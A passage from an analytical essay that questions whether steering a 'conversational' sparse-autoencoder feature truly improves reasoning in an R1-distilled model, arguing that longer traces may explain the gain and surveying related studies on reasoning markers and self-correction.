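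The account would also explain why negative steering did so little. Suppose the model solves 20% of puzzles when it writes a short trace and 60% when it writes a long one (these figures are invented). Its accuracy would be 27.1% if about 18% of its traces were long, 54.8% if 87% were, and 23.8%, the result at −10, if about 10% were. In that case, the model was already writing mostly short traces, so steering it further toward them could hardly change its accuracy.

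A change of mode can easily have an effect this large. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B scored 81.3% on the 2024 AIME competition with long reasoning and 25.3% when prompted to skip it. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) also reports that models trained on R1's output give better answers with explicit reasoning across diverse domains, and shows that small changes to their activations during reasoning can flip the final answer.

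Some evidence suggests that the two modes also differ inside the model. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another model trained on R1's output. In thinking mode, the model relied on a few strongly active features and reasoned in words. In non-thinking mode, its activity was more diffuse and it worked more in symbols. Suppressing the most active features in thinking mode made the text longer and more self-reflective but less informative, so interference alone can produce hesitant, self-questioning prose. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, the answers improved, so the longer traces are unlikely to have been only a reaction to interference.

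Kim and colleagues adjusted the conversational counts and the diversity measures for length, but they describe no such adjustment for accuracy. The 27.1% and 54.8% are unadjusted percentages, and the regression on random features adjusts only for the problem. They don't mention length when describing the steering path model either. Its two paths add up to .294, slightly more than the raw gain of .277, so they evidently didn't attribute any of the gain to longer traces.

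Adjusting for length wouldn't settle the question either, because, as with the finished models, it could remove part of the real effect. It would be more informative to produce long traces without steering, by starting the model's trace with "Okay, so I have this problem" and letting it continue. If accuracy rose to about 55%, the feature would be just one way of starting a long trace. Researchers could also steer for only the first 50 tokens, much as *Controllable LLM Reasoning* limits its steering to a set number of tokens. Most of the gain would remain if the feature only starts a long trace, but not if it improves the reasoning as it goes.

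Steering with a direction for "Oh!" turns on the long mode, while most directions don't, which suggests that the model has linked informal speech with careful work. The society of thought theory would predict this result if the long mode is itself the society of thought. But the model learned from R1's traces, where informal speech and careful work nearly always occur together, so it could have linked them even if the speech doesn't make the work careful.

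### Adding and removing reasoning markers

Venhoff and colleagues have also steered the same kind of model towards hesitation and self-correction, but without using a conversational feature. They had GPT-4o mark the places in 500 traces where the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations at those places and subtracted the average over the whole set. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made the behaviour more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. The vectors for most of the behaviours had clearly different directions.

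Venhoff and colleagues measured behaviour but not accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether more backtracking helps. Kim and colleagues used one of the same three models, however, and steering it on Countdown with the backtracking vector would show whether a direction chosen for self-correction does as well as one chosen for conversation. If it did, calling the feature conversational would add little to the explanation.

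A feature that responds to certain words may also be mistaken for one that responds to reasoning. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues looked for features that are selectively active on the vocabulary reasoning models share with human reasoners. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such features depend on individual words. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features.

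For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples. Some activated the feature without containing any reasoning, and others paraphrased real reasoning but no longer activated it. None of the features examined passed all the tests for representing reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for this. Reasoning traces often share a word like "wait", but the reasoning around it varies. An autoencoder trained to use few features can capture the word with one feature but would need many to capture the reasoning, so it tends to capture only the word.

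Feature 30939 is openly labelled as a feature for a discourse marker, and higher accuracy under steering doesn't show that it represents debate, because pushing a feature for a word can change the style of everything that follows. In a small steering study of their own, Ma and colleagues found minimal changes on the benchmarks they used. Steering towards a reasoning marker evidently doesn't generally double accuracy, which makes the Countdown result more remarkable and raises the question of what was unusual about its baseline.

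Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, taking the markers away. They prevented models from writing words that often open a new stretch of reasoning, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "maybe" and "check". Their list covers most of the words that Kim and colleagues' prompt for the judge lists as signs of a new perspective.

The accuracy of QwQ-32B, one of the two reasoning models in the 2026 study, barely changed. It went from 73.3% to 71.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 66.7% to 68.0% on the 2025 AIME, while the model's traces became 16% and 31% shorter, respectively. Each competition has only 30 problems, so accuracy differences this small mean little. Two other models trained with reinforcement learning gave similar results.

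With the usual wording banned, the models still checked their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and verified its solution in both equations, but it no longer went back over the same algebra five times. The model kept the useful corrections and most of its accuracy without the wording that usually accompanies them, two things the priming experiment didn't separate. The ban shows that QwQ can do without most of the phrases that make its traces sound like an exchange of perspectives, but it doesn't prove that such an exchange is unnecessary, since a model can disagree with itself in other words.

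Models trained by imitation depended more on the words. When Wang and colleagues applied the ban to three smaller Qwen3 models that had learned from the output of larger ones, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and by more than 12 on the 2025 one. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models rely on the structure of the traces they copied and can't check their work properly without it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found minimal losses when it discouraged similar words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the dependence isn't universal. The difficulty of the problems may explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues' imitation-trained models coped with the ban about as well as the others on an easier competition.

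*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* also illustrates how a small change can affect a whole trace. Inserting a single "wait" made further uses of the word up to a hundred times more likely over the next 20 positions. If conversational openers reinforce themselves in the same way, a feature for "Oh!" would need to do little more than trigger the first one.

Self-correction can even occur without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through internal steps instead of written text. The researchers tracked which of several answers the model favoured at each step and counted a reversal when it held one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the one that most resembled the question on the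 surface. The difference in accuracy is only a correlation, since the cases with reversals may differ in other ways. But the model can't be benefiting from the form of a conversation, because it reasons without writing anything.

### A model trained by imitation

DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B learned its style by imitating R1 and had no reinforcement learning of its own. Steering it can therefore test how the conversational pattern affects a model that has it, but can't show whether rewarding correct answers produced the pattern.

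The choice of model also limits what the result implies about usefulness. Kim and colleagues want to explain why reinforcement learning would favour conversational behaviours, which requires that the behaviours help a model that is learning by reinforcement. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that imitation-trained models may depend on these markers more than other models do, so an effect found in an imitation-trained model could be much weaker in one trained by reinforcement.

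The 2026 study had already trained a more suitable model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown. With a sparse autoencoder for that model, the study could have suppressed the model's conversational features at step 250 and measured the loss of accuracy. It could also have strengthened the same features before training, when the model solved almost nothing. A gain at that point would mean that the untrained model already had a useful conversational pattern for reinforcement learning to find.
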